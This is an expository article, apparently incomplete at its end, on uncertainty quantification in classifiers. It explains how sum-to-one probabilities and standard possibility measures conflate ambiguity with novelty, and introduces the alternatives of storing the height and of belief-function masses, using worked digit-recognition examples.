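# Telling ambiguity from novelty in AI systems: uncertainty measures that need not sum to one

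## Two kinds of uncertainty, and what a sum-to-one rule removes

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to measure how much trust a system's output deserves. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which are programs that take an input, such as an image or a sentence, and pick one option from a list, such as the ten digits or several diagnoses. Most classifiers also return a probability vector, which gives each option a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to one. With two options, the vector (0.9, 0.1) strongly favors the first, and (0.5, 0.5) favors neither.

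A system can give two options scores of (0.5, 0.5) either because the input fits both well or because it fits neither, being unlike anything in the training data. Builders and users usually want to respond differently in the two cases, but they can't tell from these numbers alone which one they have. Some researchers therefore drop the rule that the numbers must sum to one. Possibility measures, for instance, rate a set of options by its highest-rated member instead of by a total. Other researchers keep the rule but assign probabilities to other things besides the options. Researchers still dispute how much dropping the rule gains over this approach.

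### An example with three inputs

Suppose a system sorts images into handwritten "1"s and "7"s. For each image, it gives each digit a fit score from 0 to 1, which measures how well the image matches that digit, regardless of how well it matches the other. The system receives a cleanly written "1", a stroke with a short, faint bar that could pass for either digit, and a photograph of a shoe. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

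| Input | Fit scores for "1" and "7" | Sum | Scores divided by their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (the clean "1") | (0.90, 0.10) | 1.00 | (0.90, 0.10) |
| Ambiguous (the stroke) | (0.80, 0.80) | 1.60 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Unfamiliar (the shoe) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.10 | (0.50, 0.50) |

Dividing by the sum gives the stroke and the shoe identical vectors, even though their original scores were very different. Two fit scores can vary independently, but a sum-normalised vector over two options (one whose entries are rescaled to add up to one) has only one free number, since the second entry is always one minus the first. The rescaling removes the overall level of the scores, and no later calculation on the vector can recover it. Storing either the sum or the largest score before rescaling, known as the height, next to the vector preserves this information. The height is 0.90 for the clean "1", 0.80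 for the stroke and 0.05 for the shoe.

The arithmetic is correct. If an image shows either a "1" or a "7", it makes sense to divide one unit of belief between the two. The image of the shoe shows neither, and the vector cannot record this.

The result can be worse than an even split. If the shoe's scores were (0.05, 0.01), both still very poor, dividing them by their sum would give (0.83, 0.17), which looks much like the vector for the clean "1".

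The stroke is a case of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty between options because more than one fits the input. The shoe is a case of novelty, or unfamiliarity, where the input is unlike the system's training data or its true answer is not among the options. Either condition for novelty can occur without the other. For example, a "7" in a foreign style of handwriting may be unlike the training images even though "7" is one of the options. Decision theorists use "ambiguity" differently, to describe a choice in which the probabilities are unknown, such as a bet on an urn whose mix of colours is undisclosed.

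Research on classifiers that may decline to answer uses a similar pair of terms. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, and traces novel inputs to gaps in the training set, deliberately misleading examples, broken sensors and gradual change in the data. Its "ambiguity" is broader than the definition above because it also covers regions where the model is too simple for the true relationship, such as when the model draws a straight boundary but the real one curves. An input in such a region may fit a single option well.

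### Softmax and the missing constant

Neural networks seldom divide fit scores by their sum. The last layer of a network usually produces logits, one real number per option, which may be negative or far above one. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. With logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of option i is

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Adding the same constant c to every logit does not change the softmax output, one of the properties Gao and Pavel (2017) review in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*. Since exp(zᵢ + c) equals exp(c) times exp(zᵢ), the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. Logits of (10, 10) and (0, 0) therefore both give (0.5, 0.5). Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an uneven example in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, where (20, 18) and (30, 28) both give (0.88, 0.12).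 With two options, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits.

Softmax gives the same result as plain division by the sum if the logits are the natural logarithms of the fit scores. The stroke then has logits of about (−0.22, −0.22) and the shoe about (−3.00, −3.00). The gap of roughly 2.8 between them is the same for both logits, so it cancels in softmax.

The constant may not have been worth keeping. The fit scores in the example carry information about familiarity because they were set up that way, but the logits of a trained network may carry none. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so it does not directly reward higher logits for familiar inputs. In their work on large language models, Ma and colleagues argue that logits nevertheless grow with the number of similar cases in the training data.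 They rewrite the loss as a sum of terms, some of which constrain the size of the logits. But the sum is still the ordinary loss, and adding the same constant to every logit still leaves it unchanged, so the rewriting cannot establish the claim without experiments.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on Dirty-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits to which they had added digits with several plausible labels. They then showed the networks Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They measured doubt by the entropy of the softmax vector, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly and low when one option dominates. Ambiguous digits got high entropy, as they should. But the same clothing image could get low, middling or high entropy from different networks trained on the same data.

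A flat vector is thus a fair sign of ambiguity and an unreliable, though not useless, sign of novelty. In another test in the same paper, with networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, softmax entropy was higher for an unfamiliar image of a house number than for a familiar photograph about 94% of the time. Mukhoti and colleagues note that standard benchmarks contain little ambiguity, so the confusion between the two causes often goes unnoticed there.

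One explanation for a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs is feature collapse. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) describes how the network maps an unfamiliar input to nearly the same internal representation as a familiar one, and so produces a similar softmax output. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) cites a proof that gives another explanation for ReLU networks, which consist of piecewise linear units. Multiplying an input by a large enough number makes these networks arbitrarily confident, because the differences between the logits grow with the input. This matters less for ordinary images, which have a maximum brightness, than for inputs such as unbounded sensor readings.

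### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most of the technical literature uses the terms aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives a coin toss as the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure as before a coin toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary. *Reliable Classification* (Senge, Bösner and colleagues) gives the example of a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis because she knows too little about the disease, and who can consult the literature or a colleague before deciding.

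In many cases, ambiguity corresponds well enough to aleatoric uncertainty and novelty to epistemic uncertainty, but the match fails in both directions.

An input can carry epistemic uncertainty even when it is not novel. Suppose the training data contain five strokes almost exactly like the ambiguous one, three labeled "1" and two labeled "7". Five examples are too few to estimate the true proportion of "1"s well. It might be a half or four fifths, and this uncertainty is epistemic. Five thousand examples would give a precise estimate, but the stroke would be just as ambiguous. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which someone who knew the exact probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even with several classes still possible.

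Ambiguity need not involve chance either, since whoever wrote an unclear digit knows which one they meant. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the system measures one feature but separate cleanly when it also measures a second, so the second feature removes uncertainty that looked irreducible. They conclude that whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends on the inputs, the possible answers and the family of models.

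The choice of models can also make epistemic uncertainty low for an unfamiliar input. Senge and colleagues show a point that every straight boundary consistent with the training data puts in the same class. When they also allow curved boundaries, the consistent models disagree about the point's class. The same can happen at a point far from all the data, where the low epistemic uncertainty then depends entirely on assuming that the boundary is straight.

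More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In the preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which inputs take the value 0 or 1 and every training example has the value 0. The labels at 0 are fair coin tosses, and the label at 1 is a fixed hidden bit about which the tosses carry no information. The field's standard measure counts all of the uncertainty about the label at 1 as epistemic, though no number of examples at 0 reduces it and a single example at 1 removes it entirely. Similarly, training the digit system on more handwritten digits will not help it recognize shoes. Real data sets rarely exclude a kind of input so completely, but Young also shows that if only a small share of the training inputs have the value 1, the data help very little until there are enough of them to include about one such input.

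Researchers disagree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed its hypotheses down to two, one on which the outcome is certainly 1 and one on which it is certainly 0. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if measured by disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but near zero if measured by how many remain. A third family of measures, based on how densely the training data cover the area around the input, gives no fixed answer in this case, but it is the only one of the three that tracks novelty at all directly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) says that the field needs many more concepts than the two in its title.

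### The averaged coin

Epistemic uncertainty, like novelty, can be lost in a probability vector. Senge and colleagues, and after them Hüllermeier and Waegeman, illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is α. One observer knows that the coin is fair, so α is 1/2. Another knows nothing about the coin and treats every value of α from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Using Bayesian inference, each observer predicts the next toss by averaging over α. The first gets 1/2. The second gets the integral of α from 0 to 1, which is also 1/2. Both predictions give the vector (0.5, 0.5), which therefore can't be used to tell whether an observer knows the coin is fair or knows nothing about its bias.

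Senge and colleagues blame normalisation. Probabilities must sum to one, so more support for heads means less for tails, and the two cannot both be rated fully plausible. They therefore turn to possibility theory. The coin example supports only part of this diagnosis. The second observer's distribution over α also totals one, yet it differs from the first observer's. The difference disappears only when α is averaged out, and it reappears after one toss. If that toss is a head, the observer who knows that the coin is fair still predicts 1/2 for another head, while the other now predicts 2/3. A single probability vector over the options therefore loses the distinction, but a probability distribution over something larger, such as the possible biases or the inputs and options jointly, may well keep it.

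### Why the difference matters in practice

Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute to Bayesians the argument that the source of uncertainty can be irrelevant when a system cannot avoid or postpone a decision. The argument no longer applies once the system can take other actions, such as asking a question, looking something up, calling a human or refusing to answer. Which of these is worthwhile depends on the source of the uncertainty and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

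A clarifying question such as "Did you mean a 1 or a 7?" can settle the ambiguity of the stroke. The same question about the shoe has no correct answer, and a user who picks "7" anyway confirms an error. Kirchhof and colleagues give a related example for chatbots, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out. The date depends on the country, which the user has not given, so even a system that knew every release date would have to ask or guess. They cite a count in which 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, were ambiguous in similar ways. When the system lacks the knowledge instead, they recommend retrieval, which means searching outside sources.

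The same applies to collecting data. In active learning, a system selects the examples that people should label next, and Mukhoti and colleagues note that it should avoid inputs with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. Another label for the ambiguous stroke would help very little. To handle the shoe, the system needs a different kind of example, or perhaps a longer list of options.

A system that can tell the cases apart may still not act on the difference. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested language models on ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked whether it was. But when they were just given the question, they overwhelmingly answered without asking for clarification, and they asked for it even less often when they were also given retrieved documents.

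## Possibility measures and the opposite ways of reading them

A system can act on the difference between ambiguity and novelty only if its numbers preserve that difference. The standard version of possibility theory can lose the difference, even though the numbers it gives to the options need not sum to one. It requires the largest number to be one, and this rule makes the ambiguous stroke and the shoe indistinguishable, just as dividing by the sum does.

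### From surprise to possibility

The economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted a measure of uncertainty for decisions, such as large investments, that people make once and whose outcomes nobody can list in full. If an investor uses probabilities, giving some probability to a new outcome means taking it from the others. Shackle proposed asking instead how much each outcome would surprise the investor. *Potential surprise* (2010) traces the proposal to his 1949 book *Expectation in Economics*. *The surprise account of modal knowledge acquisition* (Boardman, 2026) describes potential surprise as roughly the disbelief that people feel towards something they suppose rather than learn. An outcome that would cause no surprise is fully possible, and any number of rival outcomes can be fully possible at once.

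A similar measure came out of work on fuzzy sets, which are categories with degrees of membership. In *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, Zadeh (1978) gives a 28-year-old a membership of about 0.7 in the category "young". He then postulates that degrees of membership are also degrees of possibility, so if we know only that John is young, the possibility that he is 28 is about 0.7.

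Zadeh's best-known example is Hans's breakfast. Hans can easily eat up to four eggs, so one to four eggs each have a possibility of 1. The possibility then falls to 0.2 for eight eggs. The probability that he actually eats a given number is 0.1 for one egg, 0.8 for two and 0.1 for three. Three eggs are therefore fully possible but fairly improbable. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade later developed Zadeh's proposal into a full calculus, notably in their 1988 book *Possibility Theory*.

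### Possibility and necessity

A possibility distribution, written π, gives every option a number from 0 to 1. In the standard theory, an option at 0 is impossible, and an option at 1 is fully possible, meaning that nothing known counts against it. The possibility of a set of options A is the largest value in the set:

Π(A) = max π(u), over the options u in A.

Zadeh's fuzzy set of small integers rates 3 at 0.8, 4 at 0.6 and 5 at 0.4. Someone who knows only that a number is small should therefore assign a possibility of 0.8 to the statement that it is 3, 4 or 5. This is the largest of the three values, whereas probabilities would be added.

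A possibility of 1 is a weak claim, since the rival options may have a possibility of 1 too. The theory therefore has a second measure, necessity, for how certain a set is:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

A set is certain to the extent that everything outside it is impossible.

Suppose an expert examines a smudged digit and is at least 40% sure that it is a "1", and at least 80% sure that it is either a "1" or a "7". The only other candidate is a "4". Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, explain how to turn nested statements like these into a possibility distribution. Each statement caps the possibility of every option outside its set at one minus the expert's confidence, and an option with several caps takes the lowest. The "1" has no cap, so its possibility is 1. The "7" has a cap of 0.6, so it gets 0.6. The "4" has caps of 0.6 and 0.2, so it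 gets 0.2. The necessity of "1" is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the necessity of "1 or 7" is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which are the figures the expert gave.

The two measures also put limits on probability. Baaj and Marquis (2026), in *Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data*, count a probability distribution P as compatible with a possibility distribution if

N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A)

for every set A. In the expert's case, the probability of a "1" must lie between 0.4 and 1, and that of a "7" between 0 and 0.6. The limits on sets matter as well as those on single options. If "1", "7" and "4" have probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, both the "7" and the "4" stay within their own ceilings, but together they reach 0.65, and the ceiling for the pair is 0.6. The probability distributions that satisfy every limit form a credal set, so one possibility distribution stands for many probability distributions.

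### Ignorance and the number of options

With two options, total ignorance is the pair (1, 1). Each option has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) contrasts this with evidence split equally for and against a claim, which gives the claim and its denial a certainty of 0.5 each. Ignorance always involves uncertainty, but a person with evenly split evidence is uncertain without being ignorant.

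A standard possibility distribution over heads and tails cannot distinguish an even split from ignorance. One side of the coin must have a possibility of 1, and if nothing favors either side, the other must have 1 too. The formula Baaj and Marquis use to convert probabilities into possibilities gives the same answer. It sets the possibility of option i to the sum, over all options j, of the smaller of pᵢ and pⱼ, which for a fair coin is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on each side. An observer who knows the coin is fair and another who knows nothing about it therefore both report (1, 1), just as both reported (0.5, 0.5) under probability. As with probability, their distributions over the coin's bias still differ. The informed observer gives a bias of 1/2 a possibility of 1 and every other bias 0, while the ignorant one gives every bias 1.

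Possibility has an advantage over probability when the list of options changes. Suppose a system knows nothing about a digit and gives "1" and "7" a probability of 1/2 each. Its developer then splits "7" into two options, a "7" with a crossbar and a "7" without one. Equal odds over the three options give "1" a probability of 1/3 and the two kinds of "7" a combined probability of 2/3, so "7" is now twice as probable as "1" even though nobody has learned anything about the digit. With possibilities, the system gives every option a value of 1 both before and after the split. The possibility of "7" is the larger of the values for its two kinds, so it remains 1, equal to that of "1".

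A defender of probability can reply that the developer should have left "1" at 1/2 and given each kind of "7" a probability of 1/4. Those numbers are consistent, but an equally ignorant person who began with the three-option list would have had no reason to choose them. The example is therefore a much stronger objection to expressing ignorance as equal odds than to probability in general.

The maximum rule can also push possibilities far above probabilities. Ten mutually exclusive faults with a 5% chance each give a 50% chance of failure. The possibility of failure must be at least that high, and under the maximum rule it equals the possibility of the highest-rated fault. At least one fault must therefore have a possibility of 0.5 or more, ten times its probability.

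### Dividing by the maximum

Dubois and Prade justify the rule that the largest value must be 1 by assuming that the list of options is exhaustive. If it is, one of the options is true, so at least one must be fully possible. This assumption is false for the photograph of the shoe.

The obvious way to make fit scores obey the rule is to divide them by their height, the largest score. Doing this with the same made-up scores for the three inputs from the digit example gives the following results.

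| Input | Fit scores for "1" and "7" | Height | Divided by the sum | Divided by the height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (the clean "1") | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.90 | (0.90, 0.10) | (1.00, 0.11) |
| Ambiguous (the stroke) | (0.80, 0.80) | 0.80 | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| Unfamiliar (the shoe) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.00, 1.00) |

Standard possibility theory, like probability, thus fails to distinguish the stroke from the shoe. It can also make the shoe look like a clear "1". If the shoe's scores were (0.05, 0.01), dividing by the height would give (1.00, 0.20) and a necessity of 0.80 for "1", not far below the 0.89 of the clean "1".

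Converting a classifier's probabilities into possibilities does not help either. Baaj and Marquis show that their conversion from probability vectors to max-normalised possibility vectors is one-to-one and can be reversed exactly, so the possibility vector holds the same information as the probability vector.

As with division by the sum, a system can still separate the stroke from the shoe if it stores the height, which is 0.80 for the stroke and 0.05 for the shoe. It also needs the normalised vector to tell the ambiguous stroke from the clean "1", because their heights are close, at 0.80 and 0.90.

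### What a low height means

A possibility distribution is subnormal if its height is below one, and the formulas for possibility and necessity then give contradictory bounds on probability. For the shoe, "1" and "7" each have a necessity of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The possibility of "1" is 0.05, so its probability would have to be at least 0.95 and at most 0.05. Even if the height is only slightly below one, no probability distribution is compatible, because the options together have a probability of 1, which exceeds the upper bound set by their possibility, the height.

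Lawson (2026) deals with this in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, which proposes a scorecard for weather forecasts. The paper calculates necessity after dividing by the height and reports the shortfall, one minus the height, alongside it. For the shoe, both necessities are then 0 and the shortfall is 0.95. The arithmetic works, but it leaves open what the shortfall measures. Researchers have treated it as contradiction, as ignorance and as a sign that an option is missing.

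*Inconsistency Management from the Standpoint of Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) treats a subnormal distribution, one whose highest value is below 1, as partly contradictory, and a distribution of zeros as a full contradiction. In this framework, low values arise when several statements each rule something out. Suppose one sensor is 90% certain that a digit is a "1", which caps "7" at 0.1, and another is 80% certain that it is a "7", which caps "1" at 0.2. Taking the lowest cap for each option gives (0.2, 0.1). The shortfall from 1 is 0.8, the certainty of the weaker of the two conflicting statements. The values are low because the sensors provide strong but conflicting evidence, not because evidence is lacking.

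Some conclusions can still be drawn from partly contradictory information. Lang, Dubois and Prade (2013), in *A Logic of Graded Possibility and Certainty Coping with Partial Inconsistency*, imagine experts discussing an election. The experts are fairly certain (0.8) that some hostages will be freed, and moderately certain (0.6) that if they are, a candidate named Peter will win. They are also almost certain (0.9) that a scandal would make him lose, but only weakly certain (0.3) that there will be one. The four statements cannot all be true, and the height is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of 1. This shortfall equals the certainty of the least certain of the conflicting statements. Conclusions with a higher certainty still hold, so the experts can conclude, with certainty 0.6, that Peter will win.

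Lawson uses "ignorance" for the same quantity, one minus the height. He contrasts a statistician who puts a coin at 50:50 after a hundred flips with a pundit who gives even odds on a match between two obscure teams that have never met. In his scheme, the coin forecast has full height, so its two equally rated outcomes get (1, 1), while the match forecast is subnormal. Dubois and Prade use (1, 1) for total ignorance, so a forecaster who is totally ignorant in their sense scores zero on Lawson's measure. Lawson says that low height can come from conflicting evidence as well as from conditions outside a system's training, so "ignorance" is a loose name for this quantity.

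The shortfall may also mean that the list of options is incomplete. *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (2013) discusses a person who lists possible worlds but, because of limited understanding, cannot imagine all of them. In that framework, which uses belief functions, the shortfall corresponds to the evidence assigned to no option. Shackle had already proposed a "residual hypothesis" for outcomes that nobody had thought of.

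Adding a "neither" option to the digit system makes this reading precise. The largest value must now be 1, and none of the three example inputs scores 1 for either digit, so "neither" always has a possibility of 1. Its necessity is the shortfall, one minus the larger digit score, which is 0.10 for the clean "1", 0.20 for the stroke and 0.95 for the shoe. Lang and colleagues also use an extra element to account for the shortfall, but theirs is an "absurd" world in which every statement is true, so it still represents contradiction. They mention that databases have used an extra element for an attribute that does not apply to an item. This is closer to the case of the shoe, because the question "Which digit is it?" has no answer there.

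The readings differ mainly because the numbers come from different procedures. If a system gets its values by combining rules or sensors that exclude options, a low height means that the rules or sensors conflict. If it compares the input separately with each option, a low height means that nothing matches well, but it does not show why. A "7" in a foreign style of handwriting may score as badly as the shoe, although "7" is on the list. An ordinary "7" may also score that badly if the scoring function is poor.

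### Three conventions for the same pair of numbers

Zadeh's step from fit to possibility helps explain how the conventions became mixed. He took one description, "young", and rated how well different ages fit it. Some ages, such as 15, fit perfectly, so the largest value is 1. A classifier with fit scores instead takes one input and compares it with several descriptions, one per option, and the input may not fit any of them.

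Possibility theory has a measure closer to a fit score, which Dubois and Prade call guaranteed possibility. It measures how far the evidence positively supports an option. With two options, ordinary possibilities start at (1, 1) and go down as evidence excludes options, while guaranteed possibilities start at (0, 0) and go up as supporting evidence comes in.

Senge and colleagues use a third convention, in which the numbers depend on how well different models fit the training data. Both numbers are high when some well-fitting models strongly favor one option and others strongly favor the other. Both are low when the well-fitting models all give the two options nearly equal probabilities.

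| Convention | (high, high) | (low, low) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not ruled out" (standard possibility theory) | Ignorance: nothing excludes either option | Contradiction: the evidence excludes both options |
| Fit score | Ambiguity: the input matches both options | Novelty: the input matches neither option |
| Senge and colleagues | Ignorance: plausible models strongly support each option | A known chance, such as a toss of a coin known to be fair |

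Lawson's forecasts give high values to the well-tested coin and low values to the unknown match. Senge and colleagues use the opposite convention on the same example, giving low values to a known fair coin and high values to ignorance.

All of these conventions use numbers from 0 to 1, so software will not report an error if one component writes in one convention and another reads in a different one. Suppose one component writes fit scores and a second reads them as standard possibilities. The shoe's scores are (0.05, 0.05), from which the second component calculates a necessity of 0.95 for both "1" and "7". A rule that accepts any answer with a necessity above 0.9 would then accept the shoe as either digit, and the program's choice may depend only on which it checks first.

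The opposite mistake is just as easy. A component that follows the standard convention outputs (1, 1) when it has no information about the shoe. If the next component reads those values as fit scores, it treats the image as a perfect match for both digits and prompts the user to choose between them.

A reader who instead follows the convention of Senge and colleagues will misjudge when more data would help. They will treat the stroke's fit scores of (0.80, 0.80) as a lack of knowledge and request more labels for similar strokes, which would help very little. They will treat the shoe's (0.05, 0.05) as pure chance and conclude that more data would be useless, although the system lacks examples of objects that are not digits.

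A builder can prevent these mistakes by documenting what (1, 1) and (0, 0) mean wherever one component passes numbers to another. Naming a variable "possibility" is not enough, since people use the word for all three conventions.

### Updating by division by the largest value

Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, derive a possibilistic version of Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis θ and data y, it is

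π(θ | y) = π(θ) L(θ | y) / sup π(θ′) L(θ′ | y), with the supremum over all hypotheses θ′.

π(θ) is the possibility of the hypothesis θ before the data are observed, and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the hypothesis explains the data. The supremum, written sup, is the largest value of the product, or the limit it approaches if there is no largest value. Ordinary Bayes' rule has the same numerator but divides by the sum or integral of the products.

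An observer who knows nothing about a coin gives every bias α a possibility of 1. If the first toss is a head, the likelihood is α, its largest value is 1, and the new possibility of each bias is α. If the second toss is a tail, the product becomes α(1 − α). Its largest value is 1/4, at α = 1/2, so dividing by it gives an updated possibility of 4α(1 − α). A bias of 1/2 now has a possibility of 1, and a bias of 0.9 has 0.36.

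Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif derive the rule in two ways. The first derivation requires that updating neither create nor lose information, which they measure by the negative logarithm of possibility. The second starts from consistency conditions, such as that learning two facts in turn should give the same result as learning both together. They say that the first derivation assumes that independent pieces of information combine by multiplication. Other ways of combining them lead to other rules.

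Dubois and Prade describe two rules for conditioning, one based on the product and one on the minimum. Suppose the expert, who rates "1", "7" and "4" at 1, 0.6 and 0.2, learns that the digit is not a "1". The product rule divides the remaining values by 0.6, which gives 1 for "7" and about 0.33 for "4". The minimum rule raises the larger value to 1 and leaves the smaller one at 0.2. It depends only on the order of the values, so it suits scales on which ratios have no meaning.

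Under the product rule, updating removes the height just as max-normalisation does. If the options are hypotheses with prior possibilities of (1, 1) and the fit scores are the likelihoods, the stroke and the shoe both end up at (1, 1), and their heights of 0.80 and 0.05 remain only in the divisor. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, interpret this divisor as the consistency between the prior and the likelihood, and note that it can be used to detect outliers. A system meant to detect novelty should therefore store the divisor.

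Only some definitions of the divisor are suitable. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif first divide the likelihood by its largest value, which turns the shoe's scores into (1, 1) before they apply the prior. Their degree of consistency for the shoe is then 1, the best possible value, and it falls only when the prior and the data disagree. Singh and colleagues skip that first division, and their divisor for the shoe is 0.05.

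But their divisor can also be low for a familiar input. If the prior strongly favors "1", at (1, 0.05), and the fit scores strongly favor "7", at (0.05, 1), both products are 0.05. The divisor is then 0.05 and the updated pair is (1, 1), as for the shoe. The two cases differ in their largest fit score before the prior is applied, which is 1 for this input and 0.05 for the shoe.

### No frequencies and no fixed scale

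As Lawson stresses for his forecasts, a possibility of 0.7 does not mean that the outcome happens 70% of the time. A tester therefore cannot check possibilities the way people usually check probabilities, by counting how many of the cases rated 0.7 came true. If possibility and necessity are read as limits on probability, a tester can still make a looser check, because events with a necessity of at least 0.9 should occur at least 90% of the time. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001) offer another interpretation, based on betting odds, in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*. Fit scores do not support either interpretation unless someone establishes it separately.

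There is also more than one way to turn possibilities into predictions. After a single head, the initially ignorant observer gives each bias α a possibility of α. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif define an upper limit on the probability of a future outcome as the largest product of a bias's possibility and the chance of the outcome under that bias. For a tail, this is the largest value of α(1 − α), or 0.25. The Bayesian observer who started from a uniform distribution gives a tail a probability of 1/3, which is above that limit, so an upper limit defined this way is not necessarily cautious. A Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works without additive probabilities, gives an upper limit of 1/2 from the same possibilities.

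The numbers may not have a fixed scale either. Raising every value in a max-normalised distribution to the same positive power keeps the options in the same order and the largest value at 1, but it can change the necessities. For example, taking the square root of (1, 0.25) gives (1, 0.5), which lowers the necessity of the first option from 0.75 to 0.5. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif treat the power as the strength of the evidence. A likelihood from a genuine model of how the data arise already has a set strength, unlike one built from a loss function, which scores how badly a hypothesis does. The missing strength cannot be learned from the data, because the degree of consistency never rises as the power grows, so a search for the most consistent power always ends at the smallest one allowed.

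Dubois and Prade list several kinds of possibility scale, from a plain ranking of the options to numbers that users can meaningfully multiply. On a purely ordinal scale, any increasing transformation that keeps 0 and 1 fixed preserves all the information. The height can then rank inputs by familiarity, but its numerical value has no meaning of its own.

This affects any threshold on the height. Raising all the fit scores in the digit example to the power 0.1 moves the stroke's height from 0.80 to about 0.98 and the shoe's from 0.05 to about 0.74. The shoe still ranks lower, but a rule that flags inputs with heights below 0.5 as unfamiliar no longer flags it. The builder has to set the threshold using scored examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and set it again whenever the scoring function changes.

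## Belief functions and evidence counts

A possibility distribution gives a number to each option, while a belief function starts from numbers for sets of options. A sensor that can't distinguish a "1" from a "7" can therefore assign support to the pair without dividing it between the two digits. The statistician Arthur Dempster introduced the mathematics, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in 1976. The theory represents conflicting evidence separately from missing evidence, and one version also allows for an answer that is not on the list.

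### Mass on sets of options

A mass function, written m, divides one unit of evidence among sets of options. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, gives the example of a car whose software sorts objects into pedestrians, vehicles and anything else. The software reports "pedestrian or vehicle", and there is a 10% chance that its sensor is faulty. The set {pedestrian, vehicle} gets a mass of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 goes to the set of all three categories, because a faulty sensor provides no information about the object.

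Two measures follow from the masses. The belief in a set A counts the evidence that supports A, and the plausibility of A counts the evidence that is compatible with it:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that share an option with A

In the car's case, "pedestrian" and "vehicle" each have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, since nothing supports either one in particular and nothing counts against it. "Anything else" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.1. The three beliefs add up to 0 and the three plausibilities to 2.1. The values for single options need not sum to one because a mass of 0.9 on a pair supports the pair without supporting either member. The masses, which belief functions assign to sets of options, still sum to one.

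The next table applies this to a digit system with the options "1", "7" and "4". The masses are made up.

| Evidence | Masses | Beliefs in "1", "7", "4" | Plausibilities of "1", "7", "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports "1" | 0.9 on {1}, 0.1 on the whole list | 0.9, 0, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Conflicts | 0.45 on {1}, 0.45 on {7}, 0.1 on the whole list | 0.45, 0.45, 0 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.1 |
| Counts only against "4" | 0.9 on {1, 7}, 0.1 on the whole list | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0.1 |
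| None | 1 on the whole list | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

An ambiguous stroke could produce either of the two middle rows. If one feature of the stroke favors "1" and another favors "7", the evidence conflicts. If the system only recognises that the stroke is one of the two, the mass belongs on the pair. But if the list contained only "1" and "7", the pair would be the whole list, so a stroke recognised only as one of the two would get the same masses as an input with no evidence.

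The bottom row also describes the shoe imperfectly. Mass on the whole list means that any of the options could be the answer, but the shoe is none of them.

Possibility measures are the special case in which the sets with mass are nested, each inside the next. The plausibility of a set then equals the largest plausibility among its members. For example, masses of 0.4 on {1}, 0.4 on {1, 7} and 0.2 on the whole list describe the expert who was 40% sure of a "1" and 80% sure of "1 or 7". The plausibilities are 1 for "1", 0.6 for "7" and 0.2 for anything else on the list, the same as the possibilities that the expert's statements gave.

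A system that has to act often needs ordinary probabilities. Philippe Smets proposed dividing the mass of each set equally among its members, which gives the pignistic probabilities. In the table, the second and third rows both become about (0.48, 0.48, 0.03), and the bottom row becomes a third for each option. With only two options, evenly conflicting evidence and no evidence both become (0.5, 0.5). This conversion discards the distinction that the masses were meant to record, so a system should use the masses to check for ambiguity and novelty before converting them.

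### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

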